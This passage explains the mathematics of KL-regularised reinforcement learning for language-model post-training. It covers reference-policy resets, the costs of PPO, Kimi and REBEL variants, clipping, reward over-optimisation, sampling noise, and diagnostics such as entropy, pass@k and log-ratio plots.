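An inner loop of gradient steps then looks for a policy π_(k+1) close to this target. With T exact rounds, the earlier bound of log(C)/(ηT) on the gap to the highest reward would hold, where C is the base model's coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that approximate rounds do almost as well. If every round satisfies

KL(π_(k+1)‖π̂_k) ≤ 1 / (64 C T² log(eT))

then the final gap is at most log(2C)/(ηT). For most prompts, every policy along the way also gives an optimal response at least half as often as the base model did.

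The tolerance has to be small because losing a rare response adds very little to the KL divergence. If a policy matches the target except that it never gives a response of probability p, the divergence is log(1/(1 − p)), or about p when p is small. To protect a response that the base model gives once in a thousand attempts, the total error must therefore be well below 0.001. The factor T² allows for errors that accumulate over the rounds.

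This is demanding in practice. With C = 6, η = 1 and a target gap of 0.1, the theorem requires 25 rounds, and each round must end within a KL divergence of about 10⁻⁶ of its target policy. The coverage guarantee then holds for at least 76% of prompts.

Such accuracy is easier to reach when each round is strongly regularised. With a fixed reference, getting within ε of the highest reward can require η of order 1/ε, so the target and reference probabilities of some responses may differ by a factor of exp(1/ε). With resets, η can stay constant, and if rewards lie between 0 and 1, η = 1 limits this factor to e in each round.

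This matters because the objective in each round is not concave in the parameters. For softmax linear policies with rewards linear in the same features, Huang and colleagues prove a weaker substitute for concavity:

gap(θ) ≤ ½ W ⟨∇J_k(θ), θ̂_k − θ⟩

Here J_k is expected reward minus (1/η) KL(π‖π_k), the gap is how far J_k falls below its maximum, θ̂_k are the target's parameters, and W is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the target to its probability under the current policy. Coverage collapse makes W enormous, and the inequality then allows the gradient to be nearly zero far from the optimum. If B is the length of the longest feature vector times the length of the reward's weight vector, then with η = 1/B, W never exceeds e⁴ ≈ 55 during the inner loop, and the importance ratios never exceed e⁸ ≈ 3,000. These bounds are large, but they do not grow as the target gap shrinks.

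In the 102-response problem, APMD with η = 0.78 reached a reward of 0.99 after 2,911 steps when the reference was reset every 100 steps, and after 520 steps when it was reset every 10. With the fixed reference, reaching that reward took 7,364 steps.

### What the PPO, Kimi and REBEL variants cost

APMD doesn't specify how the inner loop finds its target. Huang and colleagues analyse PPO with a KL penalty to the latest policy, both with and without clipping. They also analyse the squared losses described earlier, which reset the reference because their log-ratio has π_k in the denominator. The table omits constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on the allowed failure probability. R is the largest absolute reward, d is the number of features and |Π| is the number of policies in a finite set.

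| Method | KL weight 1/η in each round | Gradient steps | Sampled responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without clipping | B | CB³/ε³ | CB³d/ε³ |
| PPO with clipping | R | no general bound | CR³ log\|Π\|/ε³ |
| Kimi loss, mean reward | C^(1/4) B^(3/2)/√ε | C^(5/4) B^(7/2)/ε^(7/2) | C^(5/4) B^(7/2) d/ε^(7/2) |
| Kimi loss, sampled normaliser | B | CB³/ε³ | C^(3/2) B⁴d/ε⁴ |
| REBEL, both responses from π_k | 2B/log(2C) | CB³/ε³ | CB³/ε³ |

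The common factor C/ε³ follows from the theorem on approximate rounds. The number of rounds, T, grows as 1/ε, and the number of steps in each round grows as the inverse of the tolerance, or roughly as CT². Halving ε therefore multiplies the total number of steps by about 8.

The mean-reward Kimi loss needs more rounds because its minimiser is not the exact target. Shorter steps reduce this bias, and the bound grows by a factor of 11 when ε halves. In return, the loss is convex in the parameters for softmax linear policies. The sampled normaliser permits longer steps, but the number of extra responses it needs per prompt grows as 1/ε, so halving ε multiplies its total samples by 16. This fits the instability Xu and colleagues observed when training with a sampled normaliser. REBEL has the best bound on samples, with only a logarithmic dependence on d, because its target has zero loss on every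 batch.

These upper bounds have unspecified constants, so they can't be used to rank the methods in practice, and they don't show that resets are faster at ordinary accuracies. Even if the constants were 1, APMD's bound of 1/ε³ steps would be 10¹² at ε = 0.0001, which is more than the proven minimum for penalised REINFORCE on the same problem. The gap ε must be smaller still before the proofs show that APMD needs fewer steps.

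### What clipping adds

Under the strong KL penalty, softmax linear policies already keep their importance ratios bounded, so clipping has no theoretical benefit. More general policies may have very large ratios, and a single response with such a ratio can dominate the estimated objective. Clipping helps by capping that response's contribution, so the number of samples needed depends on the clipping limits rather than the largest ratio during training.

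The proof sets the clipping limits to exp(−2ηR) and exp(2ηR), the narrowest that are certain to leave the target unclipped. With η = 1/R, these limits are 0.14 and 7.4, far wider than PPO's usual 0.8 and 1.2. To justify an upper limit of 1.2, η would have to be about 11 times smaller, and the bound would then require about 11 times as many rounds. The clipping limits and KL weight therefore need to be tuned together.

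The sample bound assumes that the inner loop nearly maximises the clipped objective, but Huang and colleagues do not prove that gradient steps can achieve this when clipping is active. Their result also uses plain rewards. Subtracting a baseline, as GRPO does, can change the sign of an advantage and therefore which clipping limit applies, so the proof does not directly cover GRPO. Whether clipping could preserve coverage without a KL penalty remains open.

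### Inner loops that are too short

The complete guarantees on the number of samples and steps cover only softmax linear policies whose features can express the reward. They treat a whole response as one action and don't cover tasks with several rounds of interaction. In practice, training also changes a language model's features, and the model chooses tokens one at a time, so small changes to many token probabilities can multiply into a very large probability ratio for the whole response.

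Huang and colleagues also point out that training recipes commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round. This matters because resets preserve coverage only if the policy moves within a round and the penalty then has enough steps to redirect it. As in PPO with a KL penalty, the penalty has no effect on the first gradient step of a round, so an algorithm that resets the reference after every step is REINFORCE without a penalty, which has the larger of the two lower bounds. In the 102-response problem, 10 steps per round were the fastest of the five lengths tested, from 1 to 100, but this is weak evidence about the right number for a language model.

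### Resets in language-model training

The best-known use of resets is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and others introduced in 2025. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) explains that training with automatically checked answers stalls after a few hundred steps because the KL penalty to a fixed reference comes to dominate the objective. To address this, ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and resets the optimiser's stored averages. It keeps GRPO's gradient, including the KL penalty.

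Such a stall may mean that the policy has reached π*, in which case a reset restores progress by changing the goal, as a smaller β would have done. It may also mean that coverage has collapsed, so that better responses exist but the policy no longer produces them. A reset does not bring them back, because it makes the collapsed policy the new reference. To preserve coverage, resets have to start early. Sampling a few dozen responses per prompt from the base model can help tell the two cases apart, because after a collapse some of them may score above the current policy's average even with the penalty included.

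ProRL's account of its stalls fits the first explanation better, so it is good evidence that a fixed reference limits long runs but weak evidence for coverage collapse. Each reset also clears the optimiser's averages, so renewed progress afterwards could be due to the new reference, the cleared averages or both.

According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 reset its reference policy periodically, while DeepSeekMath did so whenever its developers retrained the reward model. EMA Policy Gradient, from 2026, uses a moving average of the policy's past weights as the reference, so the reference changes gradually instead of in sudden resets. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero trained successful reasoning models with no KL penalty at all, so resets are evidently not necessary for good results. A direct test would compare a fixed reference, a reset reference and no reference, using the same optimiser,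 number of inner steps and final KL from the base model.

### What a reset gives up

Exact updates with a fixed reference approach one known policy, π*. With resets, T exact rounds lead to the fixed-reference optimum for β = 1/(ηT), as shown earlier. A developer could therefore aim for a particular trade-off between reward and divergence by choosing T in advance, but not by resetting whenever reward stops rising.

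The KL divergences of individual rounds also understate the total divergence from the starting model. In the three-response example with η = 0.5, KL(π_(k+1)‖π_k) is below 0.02 in every round. These divergences add up to 0.071 over the first four rounds, but the divergence from the starting model is 0.297 after four rounds and 1.06 after eight. Small steps in the same direction add up in the logits, and KL grows roughly as the square of the distance, so doubling the number of rounds at first roughly quadruples the KL from the starting model.

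With a fixed reward and exact updates, this growth ends when the policy gives only optimal responses. For a prompt where the starting model gives an optimal response with probability p_0, the final divergence is log(1/p_0). This can reach hundreds of nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) if the optimal response is long and has many unlikely tokens. If the rewards keep changing or the updates are inexact, resetting the reference does not by itself limit the divergence.

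### Over-optimising a flawed reward

If a program checks the answers correctly, a large divergence may be acceptable when it helps the policy solve more problems. A large divergence is riskier with a learned reward model, because the policy can find responses that the model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton established the standard measurement of this effect in 2023. They treated one reward model as the true, or "gold", reward and trained proxy reward models on its judgements. As a policy moved away from the starting model to raise the proxy reward, the gold reward first rose roughly as the square root of the KL divergence between them, then fell.

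Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much divergence a given amount of preference data can support. Part of their answer comes from an inequality related to the KL-regularised optimum. Suppose the true rewards of the starting model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For every t > 0, a policy with divergence κ from that model can gain at most

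κ/t + tσ²/2

in true reward. The best choice of t gives a limit of σ√(2κ), which explains the square root.

The data set a second limit. If people compare n pairs of responses, the comparisons involve at most 2n responses, and in this model they carry no information about any others. The policy can do no better than choose the best of those that suit the prompt. With p as the share of responses that suit a given prompt, the gain is at most

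σ√(2 min(κ, log(1 + 2pn)))

Divergence beyond about log(pn) therefore brings no further true reward, however the policy was trained. The bound does not imply that true reward will fall, but Gao and colleagues observed a fall in their experiments.

Because this limit grows only logarithmically, collecting more data cannot easily offset repeated resets. A hundred times as many comparisons support only 4.6 more nats of divergence. When doubling the number of rounds quadruples the divergence, pn would have to rise to its fourth power for the limit to match. Real reward models do generalise from one response to another, so the formula roughly describes the trend but cannot give a safe limit for a particular model.

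Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then selected or reweighted 8,192 responses from the reference model for each of 128 test prompts. Reweighting approximates π* directly, so it avoids errors from the training algorithm. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log n) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and log n explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, log n fitted slightly better. The data clearly support slow growth, because √n explained only 80%, but they hardly establish the exact formula. The largest divergence in the best-of-N tests was about 8 nats, and the experiments trained no policy, so the results do not cover long runs with resets.

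No single KL limit seems to suit every model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares the usual KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which, like a reference reset, removes the pull towards the starting model. In well-tuned runs with the penalty, KL from the reference grew at first and then rose only slowly. With the entropy bonus, it kept growing roughly linearly in Pythia models of 1 and 6.9 billion parameters without an immediate collapse, but similar divergences in the 2.8-billion model came with severe over-optimisation.

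Lambert reports that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, though training may take longer to reach that distance. As shown earlier, exact runs with and without a penalty follow the same curve, so they produce the same policy at equal KL. Any benefit at equal KL must therefore come from the approximate updates, for instance if the penalty reverses changes that increase divergence without increasing reward.

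Collecting new preferences during training affects this choice because it improves the proxy reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulates this with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation diminished over successive iterations, but the gains began to level off after the third. Restarting each iteration from the base policy was the most robust choice, although it gave the optimiser less freedom. This is nearly the opposite of resetting the reference, because each run starts again from the original policy with an improved reward model, so earlier mistakes do not carry over.

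### Using both references

A developer can also keep both KL penalties, one to the starting model and one to the latest policy, as in the exact-penalty update from the section on mirror descent. When training starts from π_ref, each exact update raises the probability of the best responses as the policy approaches π*. Huang and colleagues' guarantees for approximate updates do not cover this version because they assume the objective is reward alone.

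For a learned reward, the combination is the safer default. It addresses the optimisation problem that motivates resets and keeps the limit on divergence, though a poorly chosen β can leave π* in the region where the learned reward is wrong. Moving the anchor itself is easier to justify when a reliable program checks the answers, or when developers have retrained the reward model on responses from the current policy.

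## Sampling noise and what to measure during training

The convergence rates above assume that each update uses the true reward of every response. In practice, each update uses rewards only for the few responses sampled, which can reverse the ranking of the methods. The natural gradient usually reaches the optimum much sooner than the ordinary gradient when gradients are exact, but it can settle permanently on a worse response when they are estimated from samples.

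### How a sampled natural gradient gets stuck

Stochastic NPG samples one response y from the current policy π and uses it to estimate the reward of every response. The estimate is r(y)/π(y) for the sampled response and zero for all others. Dividing by π(y) makes the estimate correct on average, because rarer responses are weighted more heavily when they are sampled. The update adds η times the estimate to the logits.

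Suppose two responses have rewards 1 and 0.8, each has probability 0.5, and η = 1. The exact step raises the probability of the better response to 0.55. If the program samples the worse one instead, that response's logit rises by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and its probability rises to 0.832. Sampling it again adds 0.8/0.832 = 0.96 to the logit and raises the probability to 0.928. Because both rewards are positive, the update raises the probability of whichever response the program samples.

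The chance that a run never samples the better response is

0.5 · 0.832 · 0.928 · 0.968 · 0.986 · … ≈ 0.36

This product stays above zero because its factors approach 1 quickly. After several draws of the worse response, each further one multiplies the better response's probability by about exp(−0.8) = 0.45, so the chances of drawing the better response have a finite sum. A run that samples the better response first can still settle on the worse one. The first draw raises the better response's probability to 0.881, but if the worse response is drawn next, its logit rises by 0.8/0.119 = 6.7, which gives it a probability of 0.991. About 45% of runs settle on the worse response, although every update favours the better one on average.

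Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that if all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, stochastic natural policy gradient (NPG) has a positive probability of settling on any given response, including the worst. This holds for any number of responses.

### The committal rate

Their explanation uses a thought experiment in which the algorithm samples the same response y at every step. The committal rate is the largest power a for which 1 − π_t(y) shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^a. For stochastic NPG the rate is infinite, because 1 − π_t(y) shrinks exponentially. For the ordinary softmax gradient it is 1, because each sample of y raises its logit by only α(1 − π(y))r(y), which shrinks as π(y) approaches 1.

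The table shows the better response's probability after the program has sampled only the worse one, with η = α = 1:

| Samples of the worse response | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.168 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.215 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.108 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.059 |

The chance of sampling y forever is the product of the π_t(y), which is positive only if the sum of 1 − π_t(y) is finite. If 1 − π_t(y) shrinks as 1/t^a, this sum is finite for a > 1 but infinite for a = 1. Mei and colleagues therefore prove that an algorithm can be certain to reach the optimum only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every suboptimal response. This condition is not sufficient, since an algorithm that never updates also meets it.

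They also prove a trade-off between certainty and speed. If an algorithm commits to the best response and to some worse response at the same rate, and meets a mild further condition, then either it is certain to reach the optimum but converges no faster than 1/t, or it converges faster but sometimes to the wrong response.

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves that the ordinary gradient with a constant step size is certain to converge to the optimum, at a rate of 1/t, even when rewards are noisy. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the convergence guarantee, though not the rate, to every constant step size, provided no two responses have the same mean reward. But neither result guarantees convergence in a practical amount of time. Even with exact gradients, the ordinary gradient can take more than a million steps to make a rare correct response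 common.

The 2021 paper argues that PPO and TRPO are sensitive to the random seed because they are based on the natural gradient, and suggests running several seeds and keeping the best. In the two-response example, four independent runs would all fail only about 4% of the time. The natural-gradient explanation is plausible for TRPO but weaker for clipped PPO with a few steps per batch, whose updates are closer to ordinary gradient steps.

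### Baselines, step sizes, groups and penalties

Subtracting the average reward removes the problem in the two-response example. The average is 0.9, so sampling the worse response lowers its logit by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and sampling the better one raises its logit by 0.2. Both draws give the better response a probability of 0.55, the same as the exact step. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that, with noiseless rewards and the exact average as the baseline, no sampled step lowers the expected reward for any η. With noisy rewards, the proof also requires steps that shrink when the sampled response is rare or its reward is close to the average.

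Variance reduction, the usual textbook justification for baselines, does not explain this result, because the natural gradient estimate has unbounded variance with or without the baseline. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) separated a baseline's effect on variance from its other effects by shifting the minimum-variance baseline up or down by the same amount, which gives the two shifted versions equal variance. In a problem with three responses, some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on a suboptimal response, while all 15 with the higher baseline reached the optimum. A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so the update reinforces most of the responses it samples. But a baseline above the highest reward makes every sampled response less likely, and the policy never settles.

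GRPO's group average offers similar protection. If all responses in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and nothing changes, so a response cannot gain probability just because the program keeps sampling it. The paired regression loss has the same property. Neither helps when a group contains bad and mediocre responses but no good ones, because the mediocre ones are then above average and gain probability. With π_ref = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a group of 8 misses the best response 43% of the time, and a group of 32 misses it 3%.

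Without a baseline, larger groups and smaller steps reduce the risk of settling on the worse response but do not remove it. If each update in the two-response example averages B samples, the chance of never sampling the better response is 0.36^B, which is 1.8% for B = 4 and 0.03% for B = 8. With B = 1 and η = 0.1, the chance is about 0.056%. The total risk is higher in each case because a run can also settle on the worse response after sampling both. In an experiment by Chung and colleagues with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, the share of failed runs rose from 5% to 14% and then 22% as they increased the step size.

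Here, a KL penalty to the current policy only has the effect of a smaller step. A penalty to the reference policy can prevent permanent commitment, depending on how the program computes it. With β = 0.5 and a reference policy that gives each response probability 0.5, suppose the program samples only the worse response. If it applies the penalty to both logits at every step, that response's probability rises to at most 0.864, so the better response must eventually appear. If it only subtracts the penalty from the sampled reward, the reward never falls below 0.8 − 0.5 · log 2 ≈ 0.45, and because it stays positive, a run without a baseline can still get stuck. These figures come from the derivation alone. Mei and colleagues left open the effect of regularisation and proximal updates under sampling.

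### KL to the previous policy and to the reference

Logging several quantities during training can help detect whether a particular run is losing good responses, which can't be determined from these guarantees alone. One is KL(π_k‖π_(k+1)), estimated by averaging log(π_k/π_(k+1)) over responses sampled from π_k and held out of the update. For an exact whole-response step, this KL should be close to ½η²Var(A).

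A divergence several times larger means the update also moved probability in ways the advantages do not justify, either because of noise or because updates for other prompts changed the shared weights. A lower learning rate or a larger batch should help. A much smaller divergence means the inner steps stopped short of the target, so the update needs more of them. Both interpretations come only from the derivation. The divergence should cover whole responses, because an average of 0.001 nats per token looks small but adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens.

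KL(π‖π_ref) is most informative when plotted against reward. J_β falls whenever an extra nat of divergence adds less than β to the reward. With β = 0.5, for example, a run whose divergence grows from 0.3 to 0.5 must gain at least 0.1 in reward to keep J_β from falling. If it gains less, the step is too large or too noisy, or the run has passed its optimum. In a run without the penalty, an exact policy π_ref exp(s·r)/Z gains reward at a rate of 1/s per nat, so a much lower rate means that some of the run's added divergence isn't raising reward.

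This test uses the training reward, so it cannot detect a flawed reward model. Detecting one requires an independent evaluation. The sign of failure is that the independent score falls while the training reward keeps rising, as in the over-optimisation experiments described earlier. In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) recommends checking the separate components of the reward first when this happens. Stopping earlier or raising β limits the damage while the developer repairs the reward.

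### The tail of the importance ratios

In an exact step, no importance ratio can exceed exp(ηR), where R is the highest reward minus the lowest. This limit applies to single tokens and to whole responses. In the three-response example with η = 0.5, the limit is 1.65 and the largest ratio is 1.43. The highest ratios in a batch are therefore a better warning than the average, which stays close to 1 even when a few ratios are very large.

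Logging both the ratios and the probability shifts helps locate the fault. A long tail of ratios before the first gradient step comes from the mismatch between the generating and training programs, which a lower learning rate cannot fix. Qi and colleagues found that this mismatch makes the ratios of rare tokens vary widely, while the differences in probability are much more stable. If the tail grows during a round, there are too many inner steps or they are too large. If the ratios are large but the probability shifts remain small, the tail consists of rare tokens and is less dangerous. The DPPO experiments described earlier support limiting probability shifts instead of ratios, but only the derivation supports the threshold exp(ηR).

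### Entropy and covariance

Entropy, H = −Σ π log π, measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. A small natural gradient step changes each probability by ηπA. Since these changes sum to zero and the advantages average to zero,

ΔH ≈ −η Σ π A log π = −η Cov(log π, A)

Entropy therefore falls when common responses have the highest advantages and rises when rare ones do. For an ordinary gradient step, πA replaces A in the covariance and α replaces η.

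At π_ref in the three-response example, the covariance is negative (−0.186) because the best response is the rarest. At η = 0.5, the formula predicts that entropy will rise by 0.093, and it actually rises by 0.086. Entropy grows from 0.90 to 1.09 after four unpenalised steps, but falls to 0.82 after eight because the best response has become the most common. An ideal run can therefore end with falling entropy. *ENVS* (2026) warns that reductions in entropy compound, since each update samples from an already narrower policy. It also claims that online policy gradient cannot raise entropy without an explicit bonus, which the first step of this example contradicts.

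Cui, Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to language models in 2025. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a summary in the training library's documentation, they found that the covariance stayed positive during training, which explains the steady fall in entropy. Performance followed the curve −a exp(H) + b, where a and b are fitted constants, so it stopped improving as entropy approached zero. To counter the fall in entropy, they proposed two methods that target the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov removes these tokens' gradients, and KL-Cov penalises their KL divergence from the sampling policy. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) applies KL-Cov to only 0.02% of tokens. In the original experiments, KL-Cov raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8% to 52.2% for Qwen2.5-32B.

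In the later paper *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured both covariances while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and found only weak correlations with the actual changes in entropy. They suspect that AdamW is the cause, since the formula assumes plain gradient steps. Shared weights are another possible cause, because the tabular formula leaves out the effect Tomihari analysed, in which an update on one prefix also changes the policy on others.

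Entropy was also a poor guide to accuracy. Its rank correlation with average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to 0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark. When Jin and colleagues used an adaptive bonus to keep entropy near its initial level, accuracy still improved and ended up about the same as with ordinary GRPO. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that other researchers improved performance by minimising entropy.

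In the clearest experimental result, training only on tokens with non-negative advantages reduced entropy to 0.015, while training only on those with non-positive advantages left it at 0.88. These results match the effects of low and high baselines, respectively, in the small problems of Chung and colleagues. Both runs were less accurate than ordinary GRPO. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) likewise found worse performance when entropy collapsed and when it grew without limit.

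A developer needs to respond to falling entropy only if accuracy on held-out problems has stalled or the policy is losing correct answers. They can then give less weight to positive advantages, or raise the upper clipping limit so that rare tokens can gain more probability. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) points out that clipping has no effect with only one gradient step per batch, so raising the limit helps only when there are several.

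### Pass@k and lost coverage

Pass@k is the share of prompts for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a prompt with success rate p, the probability of at least one correct response is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, but pass@k with a large k shows whether the policy can still produce a correct answer, so it is a practical substitute for response coverage.

Suppose the policy solves each of two prompts 10% of the time, and training changes the rates to 90% and 0.1%. The run looks successful if we measure only accuracy, because pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%. But pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 53%, and the average of 1/p worsens from 10 to about 500.

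Jin and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they increased the number of gradient steps per batch. The scores are averages in per cent over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Entropy | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| GRPO, 1 step per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| GRPO, 2 steps | 0.023 | 44.8 | 73.2 |
| GRPO, 4 steps | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
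| Clip-Cov, 4 steps | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |

More steps barely changed accuracy but lowered pass@64, and Clip-Cov more than reversed that drop without improving accuracy. On coding and instruction-following problems, which were not in the training data, pass@64 fell from 55.3% before training to 52.5% with four steps. These differences are small and come mainly from one model, so they are better evidence for which direction to adjust than for a particular setting.

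If pass@1 rises while pass@k falls, a developer should take fewer steps per batch or protect rare correct tokens, and should do so early, while the policy still produces some correct answers. GRPO gets no gradient from a prompt when no answer in its group is correct, so Verma lists the variance of rewards within groups among the first things to check when reward stays at zero.

### Log-ratio against advantage

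The most direct test of whether a program carries out the mirror-descent step is to plot log(π_(k+1)/π_k) for whole responses against their advantages. For an exact step, the log-ratio is ηA plus a constant for each prompt, so each prompt's points lie on a line of slope η. Subtracting each prompt's average from both axes removes the intercept, which differs between prompts. If the objective includes a penalty to π_ref, the advantages must come from the adjusted reward. If GRPO divides the advantages by a standard deviation, the plot must use the divided values.

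In the three-response example, the table compares an exact step with η = 0.5 and an ordinary gradient step that reaches the same expected reward:

| Response | π_ref | Advantage | Log-ratio, exact step | Log-ratio, ordinary step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.25 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The exact step gives a line. The ordinary step raises the two better responses equally, so the rare one falls below the line through the other two. Colouring the points by probability under π_k makes this pattern visible in a large batch. More inner steps or a regression loss should correct the shortfall. A straight line with a slope below η means the inner loop stopped early or clipping limited the update. If the line bends downward at high advantages, the cause may be the mean-reward loss, whose χ² penalty produces that curve.

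Wide scatter around a weak slope indicates that noise or changes from other prompts dominate the update, so larger groups or smaller steps are needed. The plot should include held-out responses to the same prompts, because a large network can fit every advantage in its training batch. If the training responses follow the line but the held-out ones show no slope, the update has memorised individual responses. These interpretations come from the derivation alone, and a good fit shows only that the update matched the advantage estimates, which can be wrong.
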